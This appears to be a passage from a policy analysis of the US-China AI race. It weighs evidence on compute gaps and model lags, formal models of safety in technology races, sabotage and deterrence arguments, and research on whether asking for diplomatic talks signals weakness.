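The American lead is far larger in computing power. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much as Nvidia. McGuire's figure is probably lower because he compares China with all American firms, including some, such as Google, that design their own chips.

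Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. AI chips need fast memory placed close to the processor, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories make more, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplied together, the two 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

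Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines it through satellite images and public documents. Epoch AI uses images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power such a site can draw, then converts that into computing capacity using company disclosures and the efficiency of the likely chips. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that serves as a common unit. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2.

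But Chinese companies use many more chips than China produces. They buy some Nvidia chips legally, smuggle others, and rent many more in foreign data centres. In October, the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote access to foreign cloud services at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The 2027 forecast came before November's restrictions and may now be too high, but the 2026 figure helps explain how Chinese companies can stay within months of the frontier when China makes so few chips.

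### Use abroad

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which foreign governments and companies can download and run on their own machines. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, while China's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. That puts the United States about three months behind China in these models.

It is harder to tell how far this has turned into market share. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, told Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that developers had made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, which he called the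 most popular open model in the world. The variants show interest from programmers, but many may have few users.

The amount of text that models process is better evidence. In August, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI was handling for outside developers at the end of March. The two figures are five months apart, in a period of fast growth, and not every model on Fireworks is Chinese. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, but that the Chinese models K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

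Chinese developers have a price advantage, though it is smaller than some headlines imply. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability, V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than the American model.

### Whether there is a finish line

The belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently rests on the assumption that AI will improve itself. A laboratory whose models can do AI research gets better models sooner, and those models do better research. On this view, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

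Self-improvement on its own would not make a lead permanent. If a laboratory's rate of progress depends only on its AI's current capability *C*, so that d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*), then a laboratory that starts three months behind follows the same path three months later, however steep the path becomes. But if AI makes research four times faster, a three-month lead contains what would now be a year of progress. The follower would then face a much stronger rival for the three months it needs to reach the same capability.

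Such a lead could become permanent in two ways. The first is that China might progress more slowly, because research also needs chips for experiments and for running many copies of the AI researchers, and China has fewer chips. If Chinese progress were a tenth slower than American progress, the lag would grow by more than a month each year. The second is that the United States might use the period when its advantage is greatest to stop China from following, for instance by disabling its data centres, or to build defences that a later Chinese model could not get through. Few advocates of winning spell out this second possibility, though a "decisive" lead seems to require something like it if Chinese developers can otherwise keep up.

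The evidence on whether Chinese models are improving more slowly than American ones depends on the index. On Epoch AI's scale, scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining about 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, against 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. If that continued, the American lead would grow. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models were improving faster and would overtake American ones in late 2027. These projections are fragile, and scaling01 has good reasons to prefer Epoch AI's scale, because the Intelligence Index has a maximum score that limits the leaders' measured gains and tests skills that companies can train for. Still, K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill speeds up AI research directly, so at least some of the boost is available to Chinese companies too.

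Graylin thinks instead that the advantage comes from using AI. He argues that even a superhuman intelligence would need data, tools and physical experiments to discover anything new, and that these take time. He told Lindsay that the lead in the rankings changes every week or two and that it hardly matters who holds it. By his account, American companies spend more than a trillion dollars a year to stay 2% or 3% ahead of Chinese rivals that spend $50–80 billion. He also cites a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a large model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips and was only a few months behind the frontier. Lindsay compared AI to electricity, which transformed every industrial economy without any country "winning" it.

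The comparison with electricity is fair for most of the economy but weaker for security, because AI could be used to break into another country's computers and to help develop more advanced AI. Models whose average scores differ by only 2% or 3% can also differ widely on the hardest tasks, as K3's mathematics results showed. Training one good model on 50,000 Huawei chips is easier than running millions of copies of it, which large-scale research or a cyber campaign might require.

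### Whether China is in the same race

Graylin also thinks China has a different goal from the United States. He says its "AI Plus" plan aims to bring AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within about ten. He believes only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American ambition to build AGI.

Kulacki (2025) similarly reports, in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, that an expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI did not drive Communist Party policy. The expert described hundreds of smaller companies competing to sell practical products, especially robots for manufacturing. Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, does not name the expert, and a Chinese academic speaking to foreigners has reasons to make the government's aims sound modest. The article also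 acknowledges that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI.

McGuire thinks instead that fear of falling further behind the United States drives Beijing's priorities. He cites chip smuggling and distillation as evidence that China is trying hard to catch up. But smuggling is consistent with either view, because a government that wants AI in every factory also needs chips.

If Graylin and Kulacki are right, the United States could build AGI first and still lose ground in robots, manufacturing and foreign markets. Their view is less reassuring about security. Moonshot's K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was weeks behind the best American models on some tests, and an army or intelligence service could use such a model whatever its makers intended.

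### What a decisive lead would require

A lead measured in months would be decisive only if it held in the abilities that matter for security, such as cyberattack and AI research, as well as in average test scores. It would also have to last long enough for the American armed forces, companies and utilities to turn better models into working defences, and China would have to be unable to close it through theft, distillation or rented chips.

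McGuire thinks tighter export controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, which he calls "an eternity in AI development". He estimates that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, American models would be about 1.7 times as capable at hacking as Chinese ones with a three-month lead, four times as capable with an eight-month lead, and 64 times as capable with a 24-month lead. The largest gap Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months, and every measurement since K3 is well below that.

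Even a very large ratio would not remove the threat by itself, because a model far behind the frontier can still do damage. In the British and American test, K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. The network was small and weakly defended, but so are many real ones. How a lead affects the need for talks therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders use it.

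No public measure of the models shows a decisive American lead today. The compute figures come closest to showing one, and advocates are right that a 25-fold difference in chip output is enormous. But despite that difference, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only two to eight months throughout 2026. Either the difference takes longer to affect the models, or rented chips, copying and clever engineering make up for most of it.

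## Whether a decisive lead would make talks unnecessary

Even with a decisive lead, the United States would have to decide how to deal with Beijing, and people who agree on the value of a lead disagree about that. The case against talks depends on the strongest view, that a country far enough ahead can protect itself and needs nothing from the country behind it. If so, Washington should drop the dialogue. Chris McGuire thinks instead that the lead has to come before any real agreement, because Beijing will not make or keep one until it has fallen well behind. His view implies keeping the dialogue small for now and bargaining later. Bessent thinks talks are possible now because America is already ahead, which implies talking and racing at the same time.

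### Why McGuire would build the lead first

McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he handled AI and China for Biden, and he thinks about AI agreements the way he thinks about arms control. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist using an AI model to make a biological weapon, and that they believe they can close a gap of eight months. A safety agreement with any force would slow their models down, so they would give up what they care about most for protection against something that worries them less.

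McGuire adds two reasons from the history of nuclear weapons. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they say that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within a year of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. McGuire says their earlier negotiations had achieved nothing of substance. He regards the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a special case, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

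McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then kept its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which means closing every remaining loophole in the export controls. He rejects the first two as gambles, one on Chinese goodwill and the other on a disaster. He estimates that maximum pressure would stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, he argues, see American AI as a profound threat to its security and want an agreement that put even modest limits on that AI. It would keep the agreement for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

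Nuclear history does not fit this plan very well. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons throughout the 1950s, yet by McGuire's own account it got no substantive agreement until a crisis frightened both sides. This history is better evidence for waiting for a shock, which he rejects, than for building a lead.

The plan's final bargain is also odd for someone who wants the United States to win the race. China would negotiate to get limits on American AI, so the United States would spend years building a lead and then trade some of it away. McGuire doesn't explain why Washington would still want to do that. A government 24 months ahead needs Chinese restraint less than one eight months ahead, and has more to lose by accepting restraint itself. McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement today. He expects better American models to detect violations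 later but doesn't describe how a model would find a secret training run.

His estimate of 18 to 24 months is a judgement unsupported by any calculation. Most measurements since he wrote have shown the lead shrinking, though Washington did not close some of the loopholes he had in mind until November. If the lead never reaches that size, the plan has no date for bargaining to begin.

McGuire makes the most developed argument for building a lead first, but it doesn't support the idea that a lead would make talks unnecessary. He thinks Trump and Xi should discuss AI. He accepts that both countries want to prevent the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, and that this will require cooperation in the long run. A dialogue could build working relationships and prepare for negotiations, even if it didn't change minds in Beijing now. He would limit it to safety and exclude export controls.

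### Bessent's claim that the lead brings China to the table

In a CNBC interview on 14 May, recorded during the Beijing summit, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He did not think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. He also said the government would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

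Bessent repeated the argument at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) takes its headline from that speech. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that Bessent ranked the risk of China getting ahead above safety problems and job losses, and again said China was willing to talk because America was ahead. Both times he concluded that the United States had to stay ahead.

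The record of the talks gives little support to Bessent's explanation. American models were ahead throughout 2024 and 2025, by about seven months on average. Beijing sent a delegation to Geneva in that period, but then held no further official talks on AI safety until 2026. Because the lead was there throughout, it cannot explain why the talks stopped and restarted. Trade negotiations and a new round of presidential summits explain the timing better. Kimi K3 then cut the measured lead in July, and China still came to the September session and agreed to the incident channel. McGuire, who would like Bessent's explanation to be true, says the Chinese government has "long sought" a dialogue of this kind.

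Bessent may be right on the narrower point that being ahead helps Washington set the agenda. In 2024 Chinese diplomats used the meeting to complain about chips, whereas the dialogue announced in 2026 is about risks and benefits, and the channel is for incidents. But the Chinese government has not publicly adopted the list of topics Bessent gave in November.

There is also some tension within the administration over the American lead. Bessent gives it as a reason for China to discuss new rules, but when Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. If every proposed rule seems to threaten the lead, the two governments can talk for years without agreeing to limits on either of them.

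McGuire and Bessent disagree less than they seem to, because they have different agreements in mind. Beijing would give up little by reporting an accident or comparing ways to test a model, and agreements of that kind may be possible with a lead of a few months, whereas a limit on what Chinese companies can build would be a major concession.

### A model of a race between careful and careless teams

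Both men assume that being ahead makes the United States safer. It might, partly because a leader can slow down and take precautions without falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out when a leader would do so.

In one model of the AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

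Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its chance of success about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good for it when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that level of safety, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it.

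With enmity (*e*) at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20%, and a lead of 1 removes it. This is good support for the view that a bigger lead is safer. But even in this model, the one most favourable to getting ahead, better relations can partly substitute for a larger lead. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so with *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 cuts the risk to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

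The model also estimates how the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams with enmity *e* = 1 and µ = 2, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. Halving enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know they are close, and the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. On this reasoning, a meeting at which American and Chinese experts revealed their progress could make a close race more dangerous.

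### Later models change the picture

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The first state wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20.

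When small leads nearly always win, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. Otherwise it is safer on balance, because states that find they are far apart compete less. Fear of a rival whose progress is unknown can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

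Which version fits AI depends on whether a small lead can decide the race, and so far none has. That could change if AI begins to improve itself quickly. For now, much of what the two countries might learn about each other's models is already public, because companies sell the models and outsiders test them. Most of what remains hidden concerns models that laboratories have not released.

In Armstrong's model, also, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption too, and find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Even if an American laboratory took every precaution, a careless laboratory in Shanghai could still cause a disaster a few months later.

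Several later models also suggest that a country far behind may respond by taking bigger risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind delays using a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is weak or the two rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. Players in an experiment are very different from governments, but the finding is consistent with the models.

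*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing gives a state a speed advantage but a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. When the states are close and the harm from a catastrophe seems small compared with the value of winning, both race. When one is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing.

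Their formulas show how a lead can undermine an agreement to pause. One example is a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation), in which a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. If the two states are equal, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it did not. If one state instead has a lead of 0.2, enough to win 88% of the time if both pause, it does best to pause whatever the other state does. The state behind does best to race either way, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When the leader pauses and the other state races, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

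So in this example the lead is better than an all-out race but worse than the agreement that equals could have reached. It makes the leader secure enough to slow down, but it also means that the other state will not. That state would pause too only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad as a win would be good. An American government with a big lead might therefore have more reason to persuade Chinese officials that advanced AI is dangerous, and this would be hard to do without talks.

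Different values would give different results, and Roussel and colleagues simplify a lot. Their states choose only once, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. But *The IAEA Solution* reaches a similar result. It examines a pact in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. A likely reason is that a country close behind still hopes to win, while a country far ahead sees little need to trade discoveries for its rival's restraint. If so, McGuire's 24 months might be too large a gap for a deal.

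### What a lead of 4, 8 or 18 months would buy

A lead also gives defenders time to fix their systems before others have the same ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding security flaws in software that banks and other companies made urgent repairs. By mid-May, Lawder reports, the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed the flaws, and planned to move on to the larger regional banks and then community banks.

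The table shows the situation on the day a Chinese company releases an open-weight model with the same ability, after a lag of four, eight or 18 months. It uses McGuire's four-month doubling time for hacking ability. The last column is only an illustration. It starts with 10,000 organisations that have flaws the model could find, and assumes that a fifth of them never repair those flaws while the number of others still exposed halves every four months.

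| Lag | Chinese equivalent arrives | Best American models' hacking ability (April 2026 = 1) | Organisations still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | 2 | 6,000 |
| 8 months | December 2026 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 18 months | October 2027 | 23 | 2,400 |

The extra time helps a lot. With an 18-month lag, fewer than half as many organisations are exposed as with a four-month lag, and defenders have had American models many times better than Mythos Preview to look for flaws with. An advocate of a decisive lead could reasonably say the last column is too pessimistic, because better models should make repairs faster and cheaper. A community bank that would otherwise need a year to replace an old system might need a month.

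But more time does little to protect organisations that never patch their systems. Some hospitals and water utilities run equipment that its makers no longer support, and an attacker with an 18-month-old model can still break into it. The lag also gives less protection where attack is easier than defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this is true of biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody can immunise a population overnight, the way a software company can send out a patch.

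Even with a decisive American lead, the Chinese company that builds an open-weight model and the government in Beijing would also still decide whether to release it. Once the model is out, neither government can take it back. Washington can delay the release by restricting chips, but if it wants Beijing to test the model first or stop its release, it has to ask. McGuire and Bessent both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and both accept that this involves China.

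Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's general test scores, the actual lag in matching Mythos Preview's abilities may be closer to eight months than 18, although K3.1 Pro may be weaker at hacking.

A lead also does not help with accidents at the leading laboratory. While the United States is ahead, American companies will be the ones running models that nobody has run before. Chinese officials would be quicker to mistake an accident for an attack if they already believed that the United States was seeking a large enough lead to dominate them.

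### Whether China would wait

Trying to get a decisive lead could itself provoke an attack. This argument appears in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt, who led the 2021 national commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI. They accept competition and want America to make more of its own AI chips, but they argue that great powers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A rival with vastly better AI would threaten a state's survival whether or not it kept control of that AI. States would therefore try to disable a rival's project before it was finished.

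Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate attacks on a rival's AI project. It would start with spying, then could use hackers or insiders to covertly spoil training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Next, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, at the extreme, fire missiles at the building. Putting the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

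McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat to its security because he expects that fear to make it negotiate. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the same fear to lead to sabotage, which is a problem for McGuire's argument. Chinese leaders could do both, but they are more likely to negotiate if a working dialogue already exists and they have some offer to consider.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that race-to-win advocates accept. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. To be decisive against China, the advantage would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, so Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States developed superintelligence, perhaps with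 a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, but large projects are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and many people, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might choose not to attack American data centres because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning. Since a wide lead would invite an attack, this last case requires a close race, which is dangerous because neither side has time for precautions.

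Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. For the dilemma to work, a country that races alone must get 2 and the other country 0, though their table swaps these two numbers. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will also hold back. This threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9, the country would need to be more than 50% sure, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be better. Someone who thinks an American victory would be safe and permanent will choose a number above 10 and will not find the argument persuasive.

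*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but lists several good reasons to doubt that China would strike first. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computers that look harmless. The danger would grow if one side's models were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic disadvantage, and to Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips and could already be the cause of a war.

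The precedents for sabotage are also weaker than they look. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, but neither Iran nor Nazi Germany could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. An advocate of a decisive lead could add that better American models would help protect American data centres from Chinese hackers. This is a fair point, but the models would help much less against bribed employees or missiles.

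A surprise attack on American data centres therefore seems unlikely while the lead is a matter of months. It becomes more plausible as the lead gets closer to decisive, which is when advocates expect to need talks least. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sabotage also deters reliably only if each side can see enough of what the other is building and can disrupt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence can arise without long treaty negotiations. But they also want rivals to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and they recommend inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. Knowing the size of the American lead would not give a rival any of this information.

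A country losing ground might also protect itself in ways that make accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated decisions about nuclear launches might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system known as "dead hand". If China came to fear that American AI could find its mobile missiles and submarines, it would have reason to shorten the time between warning and launch and to give machines a larger part in the decision. The 2024 statement that humans should control that decision would then matter most and be hardest for Beijing to uphold.

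## Whether asking for talks signals weakness

Opponents of talks with China fear that merely asking for them would suggest the United States is worried about the dangers of AI, and that Beijing might then press harder. The request would hurt the United States only if Beijing both took it as a sign of weakness and had a harmful way to act on that conclusion. Mastro argues in *The Costs of Conversation* that governments at war weigh the same two points before they agree to talk to an enemy.

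Beijing could draw at least three unflattering conclusions from an American request for talks. It might decide that Washington lacks resolve and would rather make concessions than sustain a long contest. Chinese officials would then demand concessions in exchange for attending, or threaten retaliation over the next chip rule to see whether Washington dropped it. Or Beijing might decide that Americans expect to lose the race, which would give it reason to agree to little and wait for a stronger bargaining position. It might also decide that Americans are frightened of their own models. It could respond by checking Chinese models for the same dangers, which would be good for everyone, or by building as fast as before while it waited for American laboratories to slow down.

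### What a request gives away

A signal is an action from which others infer something they can't see, such as how much a government would sacrifice to get its way. Governments exaggerate, so their rivals give most weight to costly signals, which a government would be unlikely to send unless it meant them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or can tie his own hands with a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. In AI, subsidies for chip factories would be a sunk cost, and a president who publicly vowed never to sell China the best chips would be tying his hands.

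A government gives up almost nothing by asking for talks, and a confident one can ask as easily as a frightened one. How much Beijing can infer from a request depends on how likely a confident government would be to make it. Suppose Beijing starts with a 30% suspicion that Washington is weak, and thinks a weak Washington would ask for talks 90% of the time. If it thinks a strong Washington would ask 80% of the time, the request raises its suspicion only to about 33%. If it thinks a strong Washington would ask only 20% of the time, its suspicion rises to about 66%. These numbers are invented, but the history fits the first case better. Biden's officials wanted talks in 2024 and Trump's wanted them in 2026, and American models led throughout.

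*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can build arms or look for new allies as well as fight or back down. In those conditions, an adversary's statements can change how the state sees the adversary's intentions, even though making them requires no sacrifice. But this finding is about whether a rival means harm. Someone who fears looking weak needs a different argument, and the best one comes from research on war.

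By Mastro and Siegel's count in *Talking to the Enemy* (2023), at least one side refused to talk from beginning to end in more than half the wars since the Second World War. In their explanation, two countries, A and B, are fighting over a prize worth 1. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs B between 0.1 and 0.3, but only B knows how much. A is already willing to talk. If B agrees to talk only when its costs are 0.2 or more, A learns from B's agreement that its costs are at least 0.2. With costs of exactly 0.2, B can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting on, so A has no reason to offer it more than 0.3. B then gains nothing by talking, and if looking weak costs it even 0.01, it refuses. A therefore infers higher costs if B does agree, and lowers its offer. That makes B refuse at slightly higher costs too, and this repeats until B refuses to talk whatever its costs.

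In a second version of the model, looking weak is dangerous because the enemy may escalate, thinking it can now win. Talks can still start if escalation would do the enemy too much harm, or if the country has already shown that it can withstand escalation, an ability Mastro and Siegel call resilience. In August 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, was willing to accept a conference on Vietnam "after, but only after" the United States had established a clear pattern of pressure. American attack flights rose from 4,000 a month at the end of 1965 to 12,000 a month by October 1966, and the government became much less worried about how an offer to talk would look.

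This applies to AI only in part. The United States and China are not at war, and their officials already meet about trade and much else, so a request to discuss AI would add a topic to existing talks. The nearest thing to escalation would be a harder Chinese push to catch up, and McGuire describes Beijing as already running "an aggressive campaign" to take American AI technology. If China is already trying about as hard as it can, it couldn't push much harder in response to a hint of American weakness. It has more room to escalate in trade. Julian Gewirtz, a China official under Biden, points out in Schneider and Chow (2026), *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago*, that Beijing has used its hold on critical minerals to put Washington on the defensive.

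The idea of resilience applies better here. Semafor reported that Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI when he announced the talks in May, but anyone can make that claim. Tightening the chip rules three days before a summit was more convincing because it risked retaliation from Beijing.

### Whether rivals remember

Even if Beijing saw one request as weakness, scholars disagree about how long that impression would last. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) studied how German leaders judged British and French threats during the crises of the 1930s. They believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, but dismissed them once it shifted to Germany. If they had judged by the two countries' record of keeping promises, each concession should have made the next threat less believable. In *Reputation and international politics*,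 Mercer examined crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that leaders tend to attribute a rival's retreat to its circumstances, and so don't expect it to retreat again.

The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes a finding from Press's later book that leaders who ignore an enemy's past behaviour still assume the enemy is studying theirs. American officials may therefore worry more than they need to about how a request for talks looks in Beijing.

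Statistics over a longer period support this worry. In militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, a country that had given way without fighting the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given way for ten years. Even countries that had no part in the first dispute were about 60% more likely to challenge it. But the effect depended heavily on what the dispute was about. Giving way over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while giving way over something else had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on territorial challenges.

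These findings concern countries that made concessions under pressure, as the United States did when the Commerce Department shelved its Affiliates Rule. Asking to compare methods of testing models is not a concession, so the statistics are a better argument against making concessions on chips than against talking about accidents.

### Experiments on hawks and doves

The sender's reputation also affects how people read a conciliatory gesture. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks tested the old saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China. In their main experiment, which they describe in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president facing an Arctic dispute with China in 2027. Some read that he was a hawk, known for favouring force, and others that he was a dove, known for favouring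 diplomacy. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were.

Withdrawing made both kinds of president less popular, but the dove lost far more support. Respondents trusted a withdrawal more when a hawk proposed it, and they took the proposal as a sign that he was a moderate. When they then read that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still worse off. If voters see Trump as a hawk, he can talk to Xi without losing much support at home, and he does not need a concession from Beijing to justify the meeting.

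The reaction abroad is more relevant to the fear of looking weak. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) reversed the experiment in two 2021 surveys. Americans read that a Russian leader had closed military bases in the Arctic, and chose whether the United States should close some of its own, keep the same number or build more. In one survey the United States began as the stronger power in the region, with nine bases to Russia's seven, while in the other Russia began with nine and the United States with seven.

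| Survey | Respondents | Gesture | If the leader was a hawk | If the leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,200 | US president withdraws troops facing China | Disapproval up 12 points | Disapproval up 35 points |
| May 2021, US stronger in the Arctic | 2,186 | Russia closes one of seven bases | About 30% would close US bases | About 46% would |
| April 2021, US weaker in the Arctic | 2,389 | Russia closes one of nine bases | About 17% would close US bases | Under 20% would |

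In both 2021 surveys, respondents were 31 percentage points less likely to think that the hawk wanted peace than that the dove did. They suspected the hawk of a trick. Mattes and Weeks tested whether people favoured the dove because he looked easier to exploit, and found no support for this. Respondents were more willing to reciprocate bigger gestures. When Russia began with nine bases and closed seven, 44% wanted to close American bases in return, compared with 18% when it closed only one.

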